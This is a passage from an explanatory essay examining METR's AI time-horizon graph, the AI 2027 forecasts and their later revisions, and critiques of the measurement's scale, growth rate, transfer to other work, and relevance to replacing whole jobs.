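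The group replied to the nanosecond example that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This answers the objection, but the date still depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, the length of the first doubling and how much shorter each later one is. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. Changing the first doubling to seven months raises that to 70, while keeping it at 4.5 months and shortening each later one by only 5% raises it to 90.

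titotal also accused the group of circulating a false graph. AI 2027's website showed METR's points with a curve rising steeply through 2027, and Scott Alexander, one of the authors, had described a later version as the scenario's prediction. Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse.

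The group apologized, and later found that a coding error had made the curve different even from what the caption described. It added that the curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path, so new results would have looked more impressive against the real forecast. That makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but people were still checking new AI models against a line that the forecast had not produced.

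### Whether the graph produced the 2027 date

AI 2027's published model depended on METR's data, but the story's date was chosen first. METR released the graph on March 19, 2025, and AI 2027 appeared on April 3. One of the scenario's authors said they had formed their views and mostly finished writing before they saw the graph. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028. He said the graph was a slight relief, although most of the change had other causes.

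The AI Futures Project gave a different account on its blog, joking that the simulations peaked in 2027, which was "nice and convenient", and that this was how the scenario got its name. AI 2027 came out only 15 days after METR's paper, so the other account is more believable. The authors already had their date and could check it against the trend in METR's graph, which also gave readers a reason to take 2027 seriously.

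### The forecasts since then

The group's later forecasts first moved away from 2027 and then back towards it. In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods, which moved their medians to 2029 and 2030. In December the group replaced them with the AI Futures Model and a slightly different milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would require. A METR researcher published a simpler version in February 2026, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

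That month, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

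The time horizon itself had kept up with the faster curves. For April 2026, 13 months after the curves start, the seven-month trend gives an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives 1.9 hours, and the superexponential curve gives 2.4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, though on a revised task suite that favoured newer models. The seven-month trend was clearly too slow by then, but the two faster curves were too close together, given METR's error bars, to show whether growth was exponential or superexponential.

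Other forecasters had to choose between the old pace and the new one. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. To get there from Claude Opus 4.5's November record of nearly five hours, the horizon would have to double about every 5.6 months. Within two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

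The highest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues published in November was 27 hours, only slightly above Cotra's original forecast from January. On that comparison, her forecast was close and her correction went too far. But the November measurements used harder tasks than the suite she was forecasting, so she may have been right that models were improving on the old tasks faster than she had predicted.

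Another forecast from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year and gave a median of three years to AGI. It also predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The slowdown had not yet appeared in METR's November update, which still found growth of about tenfold a year.

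By August the AI 2027 team was relying less on the graph. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and because disagreements about superexponential growth led to vastly different dates. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

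Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the level needed for an Automated Coder at about 20. He estimated that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, so it would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, reaching that level in May 2028. A third method used AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

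The largest revision came in November 2026, and the graph was not the main reason for it. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up work inside Anthropic, and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so the evidence is hard for outsiders to check.

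Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the assessment the biggest single influence on their new forecast. They calculated that it put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder, because a company with such an AI would no longer need human researchers. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the milestone only a 50% chance of being reached before 2029.

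In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thought people were revising their forecasts too quickly. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at nearly all intellectual work before 2028. Tadepalli objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research, and its findings gave no reason to think AI would master other fields as easily.

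## Does the trend support what people conclude from it?

People who share the METR graph rarely spell out how they get from a line about software tasks to the belief that AI will soon do most jobs. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Every doubling of the time horizon is an equal step, because the scale measures the same thing along its whole length.
2. The horizon will keep doubling at about the rate it has so far.
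3. Success on METR's tasks carries over to other kinds of work.
4. An AI with a long enough horizon can do a whole job, or counts as generally intelligent.

Critics have written most about the graph's scale, which is easier to defend than many of them acknowledge. The inference from METR's tasks to other work is weaker, and the weakest inference is that an AI with a long time horizon can do a whole job.

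### The scale

The original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, so a few results could change a model's time horizon substantially. Goel, posting as shash42, pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. There were just six tasks in that range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Goel suspected that Anthropic had been wary of training its models in such skills because they are dangerous, in which case the model's horizon partly reflected a safety policy.

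Goel also thought the method itself might produce the straight line, since the models' overall accuracy and the spread of task lengths were enough to reproduce it. On this account, the line is straight because METR's task lengths are spread fairly evenly across a logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores rise at a fairly steady rate. A METR employee replied under the post that other curves also gave exponential growth.

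Another commenter saw a problem in that answer. OpenAI's o3 had scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The nine-point gain from o3 to Opus 4.5 corresponded to a roughly threefold rise in the time horizon, and a sceptic could cite the nine points instead. The fairer description depends on how well the time humans take to complete a task measures its difficulty.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR measured human completion times very badly. The times for the 97 HCAST tasks came from 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by participants METR had found mainly through its employees' professional contacts. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slow work could earn more, and the bonus for speed went only to the fastest person on each task. When METR timed the maintainers of its own code on issues from that code, they were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders. If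 the human times are too long, the time horizons calculated from them are too long as well.

Part of that gap is a matter of definition, since METR set out to time people new to a project, as an AI agent usually is. Kwa also argued in his January note for METR that errors in the human times barely change the trend's slope. Random errors made little difference when the researchers tested them. The task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grew with task length would not change the doubling time much.

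Witkin had heard this reply from readers and did not accept it. An expert may save little time on a very short task and a great deal on a long one, so METR's times could be most inflated for the long tasks. Suppose the times are right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. The true task lengths would then span a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000. Growth would still be exponential, but with a doubling time of just over nine months instead of seven.

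The recent acceleration is more vulnerable to this kind of error. Kwa credited a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the 2025 speed-up. On the second task suite, the horizon rose about 250-fold from GPT-4 to the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If a tenfold error built up entirely within that stretch, which is an extreme assumption, the true rise would be 25-fold. The doubling time since 2023 would then be over seven months instead of just over four, eliminating the entire speed-up.

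Witkin also expected the confidence intervals for the human times to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty, the intervals on the models' horizons widened by only 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so that omission makes the published figures too low. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger participants had taken the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data.

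In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the graph.

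This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the revised horizon falls outside METR's original 95% interval, but the methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also plotted each AI's ability score from their statistical model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the points matched METR's almost exactly.

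The steady rise is real, though the hours attached to it are less trustworthy. The larger problem is that METR's longest tasks take only about 30 hours. Extending the line to months or years assumes that the roughly straight relationship would continue for longer tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume this.

### The rate

So far, people who expected the trend to continue have been too cautious. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, it would have reached about eight hours in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours that month, on harder tasks.

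AI progress may slow because of what seems to have caused its recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI progress had clearly accelerated, apparently starting with the release of reasoning models in 2024. Companies use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the boost from this training would fade. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its computing budget from 1% to 50% increases that share fiftyfold, but it can do so only once. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the budget itself.

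Companies cannot keep multiplying their computing power every year if chips, electricity or money run short. But better training methods also lengthen the time horizon, and AI now does some of the work of finding them, so a slower build-out of data centres might not slow the horizon's growth by the same amount.

A return to the old rate would also delay one-month and one-year horizons by less than two years. A one-month horizon of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach it around September 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, and around June 2028 at seven months. For a one-year horizon of 2,000 hours, the difference grows to 21 months. Only a much sharper slowdown would cause a much longer delay, and METR's measurements show no sign of one.

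Growth could also speed up, and the uncertainty about that is far larger. Kwa, writing for METR, noted that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how quickly the doubling time shortens, can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. He added that there was little data on what the setting should be.

### Other kinds of work

METR's July 2025 study of other benchmarks found exponential growth in several fields. This partly answers Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a trend in software might not hold elsewhere. One reader of Witkin cited the study as evidence that the trend was not limited to software.

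The study's results on the length of the horizons are less reassuring. According to Kwa's note for METR, horizons were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen. That gap is five to seven doublings. If horizons for computer use doubled every four months, they would reach the same lengths as software about two years later, or three to four years later if they doubled every seven months.

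The method fails in some fields because tasks that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and difficulty for AI on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even in software, OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it, and Kwa wrote that he still did not know why.

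METR's tasks are also tidier than most programming. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones for "messiness" on 16 features, such as whether a single mistake can ruin the attempt and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Witkin noted that no model had passed more than 30% of the tasks in the messier half, and thought METR should have made this its main result. Kwa and colleagues found that the models they tested, which were released by early 2025, did worse on the messier half but had improved at a similar pace on both halves.

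In a smaller experiment, described in METR's *Research Update* (2025), early-2025 agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it stood, because its tests, formatting or general quality fell short. Much of this code would have passed an automatic test.

Kwa's explanation for such gaps applies to nearly every benchmark. If a computer can score a task, AI companies can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, and they do so on a large scale. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would need scorable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, and these are hard to write. shash42 made a similar point about machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, which make up much of the suite and test skills that companies were already working to improve in their models. Models may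 also have seen the answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could identify in METR's data, 11 had public solutions.

In November 2026 critics gained a new kind of evidence, from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how coding agents were speeding up its research and where their performance remained uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

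Three days after OpenAI's post, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that figures from OpenAI and Google contradicted both AI 2027 and extrapolations of the METR graph. The extrapolation Naam used put the best models' 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours by September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam added that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

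The gap is probably real, but a factor of 133 overstates it. The 26.7-hour figure is a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, not a METR measurement. On METR's own tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours, 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The gap also looks smaller at a 50% success rate. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon should be between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. These comparisons are rough because they mix different models and tasks.

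Critics told Naam that the index might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks might be impossible. The last objection could matter a great deal, because if more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible, no model can reach 80%. Employees may also assign harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. Neither possibility makes the popular argument sound, since real jobs also include vague and impossible requests. Newsroom America noted that OpenAI had reported worse performance on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and that people disagreed about how to interpret the gap.

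METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, wrote that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are somewhat at odds, though a design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being worth using.

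Models are therefore also improving at judgment, but there is no doubling time for this improvement. Matt Putz of METR expected trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### From a long horizon to a job

Even if the horizon reached three years, it would be unclear how much help the AI needed from people, as Kwa's example showed. This is because the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires them to collaborate. A date for the three-year horizon has no single definite meaning until METR decides how much collaboration a three-year task includes. Kwa wrote for METR that different reasonable choices could give quite different trends.

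Inferring general intelligence from the trend is flawed for a different reason, because an AI can have an extremely long horizon on one set of tasks without being good at anything else. The joke that Excel has a horizon of 54 working weeks illustrates this.

METR's human baseline is someone new to the code, but an employer deciding whether to replace a programmer would compare the AI with someone who already knows it. If METR's maintainers are typical, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours, or more than three working days, would take that programmer 1.5 to 5.5 hours. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from comparing maintainers with newcomers on only a few issues in METR's own code.

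An employer also can't turn a 50% success rate into reliable work just by having the AI try again. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI either passed every run of a task or failed every run 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So for most tasks near its horizon, an AI either can do the task or cannot, and a second attempt seldom helps. Someone has to work out in advance which tasks it can do, or check the results afterwards.

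The time horizon doesn't include the time spent on that checking. Kwa wrote that to use a time horizon to estimate how much AI speeds up research, METR would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand when they use an AI on tasks of different lengths. He suggested getting this data from screen recordings or the logs of coding tools.
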